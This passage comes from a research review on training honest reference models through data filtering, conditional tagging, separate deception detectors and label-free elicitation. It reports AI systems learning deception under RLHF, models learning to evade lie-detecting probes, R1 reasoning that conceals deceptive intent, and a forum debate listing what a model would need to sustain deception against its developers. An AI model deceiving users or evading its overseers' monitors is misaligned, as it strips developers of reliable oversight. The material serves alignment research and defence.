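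Tice and colleagues found a hint of this problem in a separate personality test. Each question offered four responses, two of which showed the trait being tested. On Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one and closer to chance. They think the filtered model had little idea how an AI system should behave. The filtered model did better on the main test, so the filter seems to have removed some bad expectations about AI without supplying good ones. The aligned documents did supply good ones, and many showed an AI weighing the misaligned action and then rejecting it, which the filtered model had almost never seen.

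Later training can also create a disposition that pretraining did not. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often an assistant claimed that a feature was positive when it had been told that the feature was positive, negative or unknown. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the rate of deceptive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the assistant had been told the feature was negative. In the second case, training multiplied the odds of a deceptive claim by about 16. The same multiplier would raise a model's rate from 1% to about 14%.

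Good pretraining data did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model on narrow sets of bad advice can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the data conditions consistently did better than the others. Harmless further training, with more than 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, left misalignment rates roughly where they were at the end of post-training.

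Harmful fine-tuning could corrupt a reference model only before it goes into use, while developers are training a base model to answer questions. If they reward convincing answers at that stage, they can teach the reference model to lie even if they chose its pretraining data carefully. Filtering would therefore need to be paired with post-training that doesn't reward lies, and checking for that raises the problem of labels again.

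### Could shaping the data backfire?

A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, raises a different worry about both adding and removing text. Its author, who calls the argument speculative, notes that language models write the synthetic documents and that nothing else in the corpus refers to them. Capable models are good at inferring where a text came from, so a model that understands its own situation might recognise the documents as fabricated and might also notice gaps in its training data. The author compares this to familiar stories in which parents raise a child on a false picture of the world and the child learns the truth and rebels. A model that saw itself as that child could come to mistrust its developers and be prone to scheming and deception. The author recommends honest training data instead.

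One commenter replied that no evidence supports this, and that a model with good starting dispositions seems less likely to resent its training than one whose developers try to correct it later. Developers could also tell the model that the stories are synthetic. The commenter cited Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that a source's apparent reliability made little difference to how well training on synthetic documents works.

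The author agreed that developers should tell the model, but noted that the same study found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. That study used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues' documents contained 11 billion, so its results may not carry over.

Another commenter doubted that the mechanism could get started, because a model would have to understand its situation during pretraining or else recall individual documents in detail much later. By then it would have seen many other kinds of synthetic text and would have little reason to single out the stories about AI. The author replied that, unlike math or coding exercises, stories about AI are meant to change what a model believes about the world, but conceded that the evidence for the whole argument is weak.

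Nobody has tested the rebellion scenario, and it depends on several uncertain steps. A simpler objection applies to an honest reference model even if no model ever rebels. One of the aligned documents is a news story, datelined San Francisco, July 2025, about an apparently invented experiment at a "NovaAI Safety Lab". A text that presents invented events as news to change what readers expect of AI comes close to the definition of deceptive text. Developers who filtered out scams and then added such stories would be putting a little deceptive text back into the data. Labeling the stories as fiction would avoid this, and the scams could be labeled in the same way.

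## Can a model learn from deceptive text that is labelled as deceptive?

In conditional training, developers keep unwanted text in the pretraining data but mark it with a tag, and later ask the model for text with the opposite tag. In the best-known experiment, this cut the offensiveness of a model's output by a factor of about 13, with little loss of general ability. Researchers have tried it on offensive language, personal data, untidy code and harmful requests. None of the papers that developed the method includes a version that tags text as deceptive or false.

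### How conditional training works

Developers first split each document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in code. A scoring program rates each segment. Developers choose a threshold, then put a "good" tag in front of every segment that reaches it and a "bad" tag in front of the others. The tags are new tokens that occur nowhere else in the data. Suppose a review reads "The soup was cold. The waiter is a moron." If the program looks for insults, the first sentence gets a good tag and the second gets a bad tag.

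The model then trains as usual by predicting each next token, tags included. For segments x₁, x₂, … with tags c₁, c₂, …, training maximises

log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …).

With this objective, the model learns to associate each tag, good or bad, with a kind of sentence, and bad text isn't penalised. To generate text, developers start the document with the good tag, then set the probability of both tags to zero so that the model can't switch to the bad tag or leave tags in its output.

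Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this recipe on three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal data such as names and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. An existing classifier or checking program scored the text for each goal. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens each. Tagging single segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, the approach used in earlier work. When the model generated code, they blocked only the bad tag, so the model could write a good tag before each new line. They deleted these tags afterwards.

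### How it compared with filtering

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard pretraining and four other methods. Filtering dropped documents with a low average score. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of each token in a bad segment. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression gave higher-scoring segments more influence on the model.

On offensive text, the average score of 4,096 generated samples was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, where lower is better. Conditional training also had the best score on personal data, while filtering had the best score on code style. To measure general ability, the team estimated how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model. Filtering diverged the most on personal data and code. Across the three goals, only conditional training was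 never beaten by another method on both score and divergence for the same goal.

The team also fine-tuned the models for the first two goals on eight language-understanding tasks and averaged the test scores.

| Pretraining method | Average score, offensive-text models | Average score, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
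| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The gaps between the first three rows are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The drop in performance was clearer on programming problems, where every method did worse than standard pretraining on at least one measure and conditional training did no better than filtering.

In principle, a model trained on tagged text and prompted for good text should write like a model trained only on good text, because both imitate the same sentences. Tags would therefore make a reference model little more honest than a perfect sentence-level filter would. The filter in these experiments, however, worked on whole documents, so it discarded good sentences and kept some bad ones. It also left fewer distinct documents, so the model had to train on them more than once to reach 3.3 billion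 tokens. The argument for tagging is that the model can still learn from the bad text.

Tagging from the start worked better than tagging late. When Korbak and colleagues introduced the tags halfway through training, the personal-data score ended at 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 when they used tags throughout. They also had another model write ten rounds of prompts meant to draw out bad text. Conditional training held up much better than standard pretraining did on offensive text and personal data, but every method's scores kept getting worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

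### Labels in plain words and warnings inside the text

Tags can be written in English instead of as special tokens, as Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They cut the data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. In their first method, MEDA, they put "toxicity: 0.5" before most samples that scored at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" before half of those below 0.1. In their second, INST, they used phrases such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post", and left about 65% of samples unlabelled.

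The main measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic. Averaged over four models, filtering out the toxic samples and replacing them lowered this chance by 17%. MEDA lowered it by 54% and INST by 61%, but only when the prompt began with the non-toxic label. Without that label, the INST reduction fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved. On four tests of detecting offensive language, run without labels, INST improved on the standard model by 1.3% and filtering by 2.5%.

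Coarse labels also worked better than exact ones. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced MEDA's two values with each sample's own score to two decimal places, the reduction on one of their smaller models fell from 36% to 7%. A developer who can score text for truthfulness might therefore do better to label it with one of two values than with the exact score.

Google's PaLM 2 (2023) used control tokens in a much larger model. Korbak and colleagues cite it as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

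*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended tagging to harmful text in general, such as harassment, malware and fraud, and changed where the tag goes. It inserted a single token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of their length, and never in safe ones. A model trained this way can predict at any point in a text how likely the token is to come next.

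Maini and colleagues used that prediction to steer what the model writes. Their method, Safe Beam Search, keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step it extends every candidate by one token and discards the half with the highest probability that the warning would come next. It then keeps the most likely of the remaining candidates.

After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to wear away safety training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with standard pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. A model of the same size trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Rewriting unsafe text with explanations, and adding refusals and moral lessons, lowered the rate to 20.0%. Including the warning token as well lowered it to about 8%. Introducing the token only during fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%.

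Two later studies also support starting early. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models gave more helpful answers when the tags and other measures came earlier, although they refused slightly more harmless requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* replaced tags with short moral reflections, added to 10% of documents. When the reflections were present from the first token, attacks on the finished model succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, 63% less often than without them.

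These studies measure whether a model writes offensive text or helps with harmful requests. A model that rarely does either could still lie to its users.

### A name instead of a label

In their main experiments, Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data. In another, they generated 28,872 stories (about 346 million tokens) in which a character named by a new special token follows a list of good principles. They added the stories to midtraining, then told the model in the prompt that it was that character. The rest of the training data contains a great deal about AI assistants but nothing about the new name, so the model has no other expectations about the character.

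The special-token model chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, but much more often than models given the scenario documents. The comparison with the unfiltered model is uneven because the special-token model had trained on filtered data, which lowers the rate by itself. Tice and colleagues again suggest that the scenario documents may have worked better partly because they resemble the test questions. They add that those documents are dense with statements about how an AI should act, while many of the tokens in stories go to plot and setting. They recommend a direct comparison using scenario documents and stories made from the same source material.

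A good tag indicates what kind of sentence comes next, whereas a name identifies the speaker. A name could suit a reference model because honesty is a property of a speaker. A developer could describe a character who always says what it believes, without having to decide which web pages are deceptive. But the model would then learn honesty from stories about it, which had the weaker effect here.

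### What could supply a truthfulness tag?

Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods first among the kinds of unwanted text, but none of their three scorers is designed to detect them. Unlike an insult or a phone number, a lie may not be recognizable from the sentence alone, because it can use the same words as a sincere statement.

Developers could tag each document with its source, which takes little work and can draw on evidence from outside the page. CTRL, a 2019 language model, trained on text that began with codes for its origin, such as Wikipedia or product reviews. But a source tag covers everything a source publishes. A fraudulent shop's address and opening hours may be accurate, and a respected newspaper sometimes prints a lie. The model could also learn the newspaper's style along with its standards.

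There is some evidence that models can learn which sources are reliable without being told. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on made-up statements, each marked with one of two random strings. Only the statements marked with one of the strings agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the same data. In later fine-tuning on new statements, the models made more use of those marked with that string. If the same happened in pretraining, a developer could add neutral source tags and let the model learn which ones mark reliable text. However, the experiment tested which claims a model absorbs, so it is more relevant to what the model believes than to its willingness to state those beliefs.

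Tags based on a fact-checker's score would track truthfulness rather than honesty. They would mark sincere mistakes as bad and misleading statements made up of true sentences as good. They would also cover only claims that somebody has checked, which leaves out the questions for which developers most need an honest model.

A language model could also judge the text and tag whatever it believes is false as bad. If the judge and the reference had the same beliefs, good text would be text that the reference believes, which comes close to the definition of honesty. But the judge has to exist before pretraining starts, so it will usually be an older and weaker model. Where the new model knows better, the good tag would teach it to repeat the older model's errors. Tagging also requires a way to find out what the judge believes, which is the problem that unsupervised elicitation tries to solve.

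### The tagged model as a detector

A model trained on tagged text can also estimate which tag a new text would have received. The derivation that follows uses only Bayes' rule, and the experiments above did not test it on deception. Let s be the share of text with the bad tag. To get p(text | bad), put the text after a bad tag and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token, then do the same with the good tag. Then

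P(bad | text) / P(good | text) = s / (1 − s) × p(text | bad) / p(text | good).

Suppose 10% of text has the bad tag, and each token of a 30-token passage is 10% more likely after the bad tag than after the good one. The whole passage is then 1.1^30, or about 17, times more likely after the bad tag. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1/9 gives odds of about 1.9, or a probability of about 66% that the passage had the bad tag. Small differences between tokens' probabilities compound quickly, including differences of style that have nothing to do with lying.

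The warning token in *Safety Pretraining* gives a similar estimate more directly. If the token fills 5% of positions in unsafe text and none in safe text, its probability at any point is roughly 5% of the probability that the text is unsafe. A predicted token probability of 2% would therefore mean about a 40% chance that the text is unsafe. This estimate is too low in long passages, because a long stretch without a warning suggests that the text is safe. Safe Beam Search avoids this problem because it only compares candidates of the same length.

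Rearranging Bayes' rule shows what the good tag does to the model's output:

p(text | good) = p(text) × P(good | text) / P(good).

The good mode is the untagged model with the probability of each text reweighted by P(good | text), the probability that the text would earn the good tag. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with exp(r/β) as the weight. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats both as ways of conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people want.

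Mislabelled text weakens the detector. Let b be the share of bad-tagged text that really is deceptive, a the share of good-tagged text that is deceptive, and r the ratio p(text | deceptive) / p(text | honest). If labelling errors are random within each group, then

p(text | bad) / p(text | good) = (b × r + 1 − b) / (a × r + 1 − a).

This ratio can't exceed b / a, however obvious the deception. In the earlier example of a classifier with 95% recall and specificity, b is 16% and a is 0.05%, which caps the ratio at about 300. Since 5.9% of documents have the bad tag, a model that predicts the classifier's tags gives even a blatant lie only a 95% probability of the bad tag, which equals the classifier's recall. It gives an honest text 5%, the classifier's false alarm rate.

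With random errors, the texts still rank correctly from least to most suspicious as long as b is larger than a. Systematic errors do more damage, because if the labeller always passes polished corporate lies, the model learns to treat them as good text and the ratio won't flag them. Training a policy against this detector would also repeat the conditions under which Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a probe.

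### Why the reference needs the good tag every time

Suppose the model lies 2% of the time after the good tag and 60% of the time after the bad tag, and 10% of the training text has the bad tag. With no tag, the model has to guess which kind of text it is continuing, so it lies

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

of the time. The worked example at the start, in which a lie earns 1 more reward than the honest answer, gives the resulting policies.

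| Tag given to the reference | Reference lies | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% |
| None | 7.8% | 19% | 38% | 93% |
| Bad | 60% | 80% | 92% | over 99% |

Leaving out the tag roughly triples the policy's rate of lying at β = 0.5. The effect is larger on prompts that resemble deceptive text. If a prompt is nine times as common in bad text as in good text, the two modes become equally likely and the untagged reference lies 31% of the time. These may well be the prompts on which lying would most increase a policy's reward.

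A good tag at the start of an answer may not affect the whole answer, because each tag covers one sentence in the recipe of Korbak and colleagues. In a ten-sentence answer, the later sentences may drift back towards the untagged rate. If the rates above applied to each sentence independently, the answer would contain at least one lie 18% of the time with a good tag before every sentence. That would rise to 53% if only the first sentence had a tag and the untagged rate applied to the rest. Developers could avoid this by inserting a good tag before each sentence when they compute the KL penalty, and leaving the tags out of what the policy writes.

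The prompt can also override the tag, as the ten rounds of hostile prompts showed. Reinforcement learning puts similar pressure on the tag, because it searches for high-reward answers whether or not they resemble the tagged data. Once an answer contains a lie, the most likely next sentence is often consistent with the lie, even after a good tag.

Labelling can also fail in post-training. A reference model has to answer questions, and fine-tuning it on untagged conversations may teach it to ignore the tags. Maini and colleagues guarded against this by including some tagged examples in the fine-tuning data.

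The 2% comes instead from lies that the labeller missed, which went into the pretraining data with a good tag in front of them. The model learns them as examples of good text, so asking it for good text will not remove them.

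## Does removing deceptive text also remove the ability to detect deception?

A model that has never been trained on scams may be less likely to write them, but also less likely to recognize them. No published experiment seems to have tested this by filtering deceptive text out of pretraining data and then measuring how well the model detects deception. The closest experiments filtered out toxic or medical text, and their results appear to conflict. Models trained on less toxic text got worse at detecting it, while models trained on very little medical text could still recognize it.

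A reference model that can't detect deception may still be honest. If it believes a forged press release and repeats the forged figures, it is saying what it believes. But it would be gullible, and the KL penalty would make the policy more gullible too. Suppose a user asks whether an email is a scam, the right answer earns 1 more reward than the wrong one, and β is 1. The optimal policy is right 98% of the time if the reference is right 95% of the time, but 73% of the time if the reference can only guess, even if the policy could have learned to do better without the penalty.

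### Three abilities

Filtering could affect three separate abilities. Production is writing a convincing lie. Domain recognition is noticing that a text is of a kind where deception is relevant, such as an email about a locked bank account or a story about spies. Discrimination is telling deceptive texts in that domain from honest ones, such as a forged bank email from a real one.

Developers filter a reference model's training data to make it less likely to produce deceptive text, but they would like it to still recognize the domain and detect deception. Domain recognition alone isn't enough for detection, because a model with only that ability might flag every email about a locked account, including the real ones.

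### Models that read less toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both sides of this tradeoff for toxic language in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of two public datasets, C4 (web pages) and the Pile (web pages, books, research papers and code). They scored each document for toxicity with Perspective API and dropped those above a threshold. For one version of C4, they instead dropped the least toxic documents.

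To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from four sets of offensive or hateful language and tested it on new examples from the same sets. To measure generation, they counted how often a model continued provocative prompts with toxic text. The table gives the average change relative to a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

| Documents removed | C4: data left | C4: identification | C4: generation | Pile: data left | Pile: identification | Pile: generation |
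|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | – | – | – |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | 99% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | 97% | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | 91% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | 81% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | 60% | −2.7% | −31.1% |

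Filtering reduced toxic generation much more than it reduced the ability to identify toxic text, but identification fell more than average on the hardest examples. With the strictest filter on C4, the identification score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a set designed to fool classifiers. These losses remained after fine-tuning on labelled examples, so a developer can't count on teaching detection later.

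A smaller training set doesn't explain the pattern, because identification improved by 1.8% when the team instead filtered C4 for quality, which removed more than half of the data. However, Prabhumoye and colleagues found that filtering slightly improved detection. The two studies used different models and tests, and nobody has explained the disagreement.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, gives similar reasons for not filtering pretraining data aggressively. Unfiltered data may help a base model learn more tasks, including hate speech detection, and heavier filtering could accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data. Meta also observed that models pretrained on less filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training. Meta suspects that the light filtering is why Llama 2 did not beat other models on toxicity.

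### A possible mechanism, and a test with 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed an explanation for why exposure helps. A model has to represent more features of text than it has dimensions in its activations, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

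E(i) = max over j ≠ i of | v(i) · v(j) |,

where v(i) is the unit vector for feature i. If two directions overlap by 0.8, pushing the activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.8 units along the second. Suppressing an entangled feature therefore damages unrelated ones.

In a test of this idea, a toy model with only four dimensions learned sequences from three simple generators with four states each, so it had 12 features to represent. Twelve directions in four dimensions must overlap, and the largest overlap can't be less than √(8/44), or about 0.43. In practice the average was around 0.8. When one generator supplied very little of the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text may store it along directions that it also uses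 for common, harmless ideas.

Li and colleagues then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 (about 20 billion tokens) plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points and trained two models at each step. Toxicity detection on ToxiGen improved steadily as the 4chan share rose.

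They also trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to predict whether people had judged a ToxiGen statement toxic. On average, the probes for the model with 25% 4chan text were only about one percentage point more accurate than those for the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002), but the 4chan model had more heads with especially accurate probes.

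Those heads matter for activation steering, in which developers shift a model's activations along a probe's direction as it generates text. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads away from toxicity at several strengths. The table gives the output's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the model's prediction error on ordinary web text, a measure of how much steering reduced its general ability.

| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
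|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4. When both were steered with the same strength, it was less toxic, though this advantage shrank above 10% 4chan text. The 4chan text also made DPO more effective. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan text and 38.9 for the model without it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were much closer, at 37.6 and 39.3.

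For a reference model, these results favour keeping bad text only if the developer corrects the model before using it as the anchor. The uncorrected 4chan model would be the worse choice. A strongly steered model would be far less toxic, but it would also predict ordinary text less well, and the KL penalty would pull the policy towards that weakness too. Li and colleagues mention dishonest content among the text developers usually exclude, but they tested only toxicity and leave other features to future work.

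### Models that read very little medical text

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found much less damage when they filtered out a subject. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens. A document filter must keep or drop a whole news story about a farmer's stroke, while a token filter can remove the clinical phrases and keep the rest. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

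Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

For the largest models, token removal left a model that predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on medical entrance exams and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects, with a slight loss in biology after token filtering.

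Rathi and Radford then tested whether domain recognition survived in these models by training a probe on each one to separate medical tokens from other tokens. The probes for filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those for unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as model size increased.

The team also fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. Surprisingly, the model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of general questions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. The model with document filtering refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

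Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Probes on models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than those on unfiltered models, and also worse than those on models trained with document filtering.

### How the findings fit together

The toxicity studies tested whether a model can distinguish between statements on the same subject, an ability that Rathi and Radford's filter also damaged. ToxiGen contains both toxic and benign statements about people, so a model can't solve it by recognizing the subject. The medical refusal test required only recognizing that a question was medical. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model passes it by separating tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. That shortcut fails for toxicity because a filtered model has still trained on the words used in insults, just not in insulting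 contexts.

| Study | Text removed | Production | Domain recognition | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic | Fell sharply | Not tested | Fell |
| Li and colleagues | 4chan text, which the cleanest models never saw | Lower | Not tested | Lower |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical | Fell to around chance on exams | Nearly unchanged | Fell |

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Rathi and Radford ran the discrimination test only on their 61-million-parameter models and on one pair of medical fields. Domain recognition improved with model size, and discrimination might too.

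O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering seems to give lasting protection against a model learning scientific knowledge, but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Citing earlier work, they suggest that a model may sometimes have to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. A model needs hardly any knowledge to write an insult, but it may need examples to understand what makes it insulting.

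### Deception is not a vocabulary

Lies are even harder than insults to tell apart from honest text by their words. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used training pairs with identical responses, such as a statement that begins "The blue whale is the". The prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a deceptive person in the other. Probes trained on the model's activations for these pairs picked up intent more than specific content.

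To detect a lie, a reader needs to know the facts and something about the speaker's aims. If a company says its heater has passed every safety test, the reader has to know whether the heater passed, whether the company knew the result, and what it would gain by hiding a failure.

Even a model's written reasoning may not reveal that it aims to deceive. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) examined the reasoning that R1, a Chinese reasoning model, produced before deceptive answers. When R1 was pressured to contradict facts it knew, its reasoning stated the intent to deceive in 67 to 81% of deceptive cases. When it flattered users because it had an explicit goal, the figure was about 59%. When it flattered them without any instruction, its reasoning never stated the intent, and instead argued for the wrong answer without mentioning the user.

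Filtering out deceptive text would leave most facts in the training data, because honest documents state them too. A perfect filter would also keep novels, histories, court reports and journalism, from which a model presumably learns much of what it knows about motives. If so, the ability to detect deception from facts and motives should survive filtering better than toxicity detection did. The ability to recognize scams by surface features, such as a strange sender or an urgent deadline, should survive less well.

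This could fail in two ways. First, a real filter would remove some novels and court reports by mistake, and the Pile experiments suggest how much that might hurt detection. When Longpre and colleagues left out books, which make up 7% of the Pile and have the most toxic text of its sources, toxicity identification fell by 1.3%. Filtering out documents with toxicity scores above 0.7 or 0.5 removed more text but lowered identification by about the same amount. Second, the toy experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a model that rarely sees a speaker who is lying may represent lying along directions it shares with other ideas, even if it has all the relevant facts.

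Loss masking might reduce both problems. Developers could let the model read a quoted scam inside a fraud warning but leave the scam's own words out of the training loss, so that the model learns what follows a lie without learning to write one. Rathi and Radford note that the model may still form useful representations of the masked text, which they consider a weakness but which would be an advantage for a reference model. Nobody has tried loss masking on deception, and it would need labels for individual false claims. In medicine, token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than ones trained on token labels, but medical terms are much easier to spot than lies.

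### The dispute over text about deception and oversight

People on AI safety forums have debated a narrower kind of filtering, which would remove text about how AI systems might deceive their developers and how developers might catch them. Supporters argue that to keep up such a deception, a model must know that it is an AI, that its developers would shut it down if they discovered its aims, what behaviour they want to see, how to tell a test from real use, and how they might inspect its activations. They say a model could hardly work all this out from scratch, so leaving the text out should make sustained deception harder. The broadest version would drop whole forums and most machine learning papers, while a narrower one would drop only descriptions of tests for deception.

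The main objection to removing text about deceptive AI is that it would hurt safety research. Many developers plan to use AI systems to help align later ones, and a model that has never read such text would do this poorly. Supporters answer that developers could pretrain without the text, check the model for safety, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research under close monitoring. This order suits a reference model because developers could freeze a copy before the fine-tuning.

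Other critics argue that a sufficiently capable system would rediscover deception however clean its data. Supporters reply that they want to avoid training on text that makes an AI more inclined to deceive, not to hide the existence of deception, and that a model that later learns about deception as a fact need not acquire the inclination. A compromise from the same discussion is to keep the text and insert comments that describe better behaviour, which resembles the labelling methods in the previous section.

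Results from image generators partly support the critics. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), generators trained on no unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Even with a text encoder built for safety, the rate of unsafe images was 9.6%. Further training on only safe images then raised the rate by about 9 percentage points. If language models behave similarly, harmless post-training could bring back behaviour that filtering had reduced.

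This objection applies more to the policy than to the reference. Once developers freeze the reference, it can learn only from its prompt, while the policy keeps training and can learn that lying increases its reward. But prompts can still teach a lot. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might recover a filtered ability from a few documents the filter missed, or from examples that a search tool adds to the prompt.

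It is also unclear how much filtering helps. For models that had also read about well-behaved AI systems, Tice and colleagues judged the gains too small to justify the complexity of filtering and the risk of losing useful data. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering against misalignment, including filtering out text on AI evaluations and monitoring, but they haven't tested this.

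### A filtered reference with a separate detector

A developer could train separate models to serve as the reference and to detect deception. The reference has to give lies a low probability, so its data could be heavily filtered, while the detector could be trained on everything, including scams. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar split for dangerous knowledge, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users.

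The split wouldn't require two complete pretraining runs. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, and that starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. They point out that a developer could therefore restore the missing material to a filtered model with fairly little compute. To get a detector, the developer would freeze one copy of the filtered model as the reference and train another on the removed text.

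The detector also needs examples of lies, and filtering makes these harder to collect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a large training set for lie-detecting probes that takes many of its falsehoods from the model being studied. The model plays social deception games, abandons correct answers under pressure, or speaks as a character. An AI judge labels each answer as truthful, untruthful, ambiguous or unverifiable, and the researchers discard many of the examples. They estimate informally that this cut the share of wrong labels from around 6% to less than 2%. The judge assesses whether answers are true, so the labels measure honesty only when there is other evidence of what the model believed, such as a correct answer it gave before abandoning it.

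The probe reads the policy's activations, so if Li and colleagues are right about entanglement, it would work less well on a policy that started from a model trained on filtered data. The developer might do better to start the policy from an unfiltered model and use the KL penalty to keep it close to the filtered reference. This is possible as long as both models use the same tokenizer. The unfiltered policy would start further from the reference, so training would first have to bring it closer.

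The detector should also not depend on the classifier that filtered the data. If both rely on the same labels, a lie that the filter misses stays in the reference's training data and also escapes the detector. A tagged model that serves as both reference and detector has this weakness. Separately built tools do disagree about harmful content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of harmful-content filters, describes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that the pretraining filters kept, although two separate safety models classified it as unsafe and a third as controversial. Separate deception detectors may still miss the same lies, since people and models both tend to assume that others are truthful.

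Using the detector's verdicts as a reward would encourage the model to evade the detector, as Cundy and Gleave observed, although a strong KL penalty limited the evasion in their experiments. Developers could instead use the detector only to monitor the finished model.

The detector could also make the policy less gullible. When a user asks whether an email is a scam, the developer can add the detector's verdict to the prompt for both the policy and the reference. The reference then only has to report that verdict, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy towards a guess.

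## How can a model's beliefs be drawn out without labels?

Unsupervised elicitation takes a finished model and a list of unlabelled questions, and searches for the answers that the model itself treats as true. Unlike filtering and tagging, it doesn't require anyone to decide which text is deceptive. The search relies on true statements fitting together. If Lima is south of Quito, then Quito isn't south of Lima, and both facts agree with the maps, climates and flight routes the model has read about. A model that predicts text well probably keeps track of which claims are true, because this helps it predict what comes next. The answers that fit together best may therefore be the ones it believes.

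### Searching the activations

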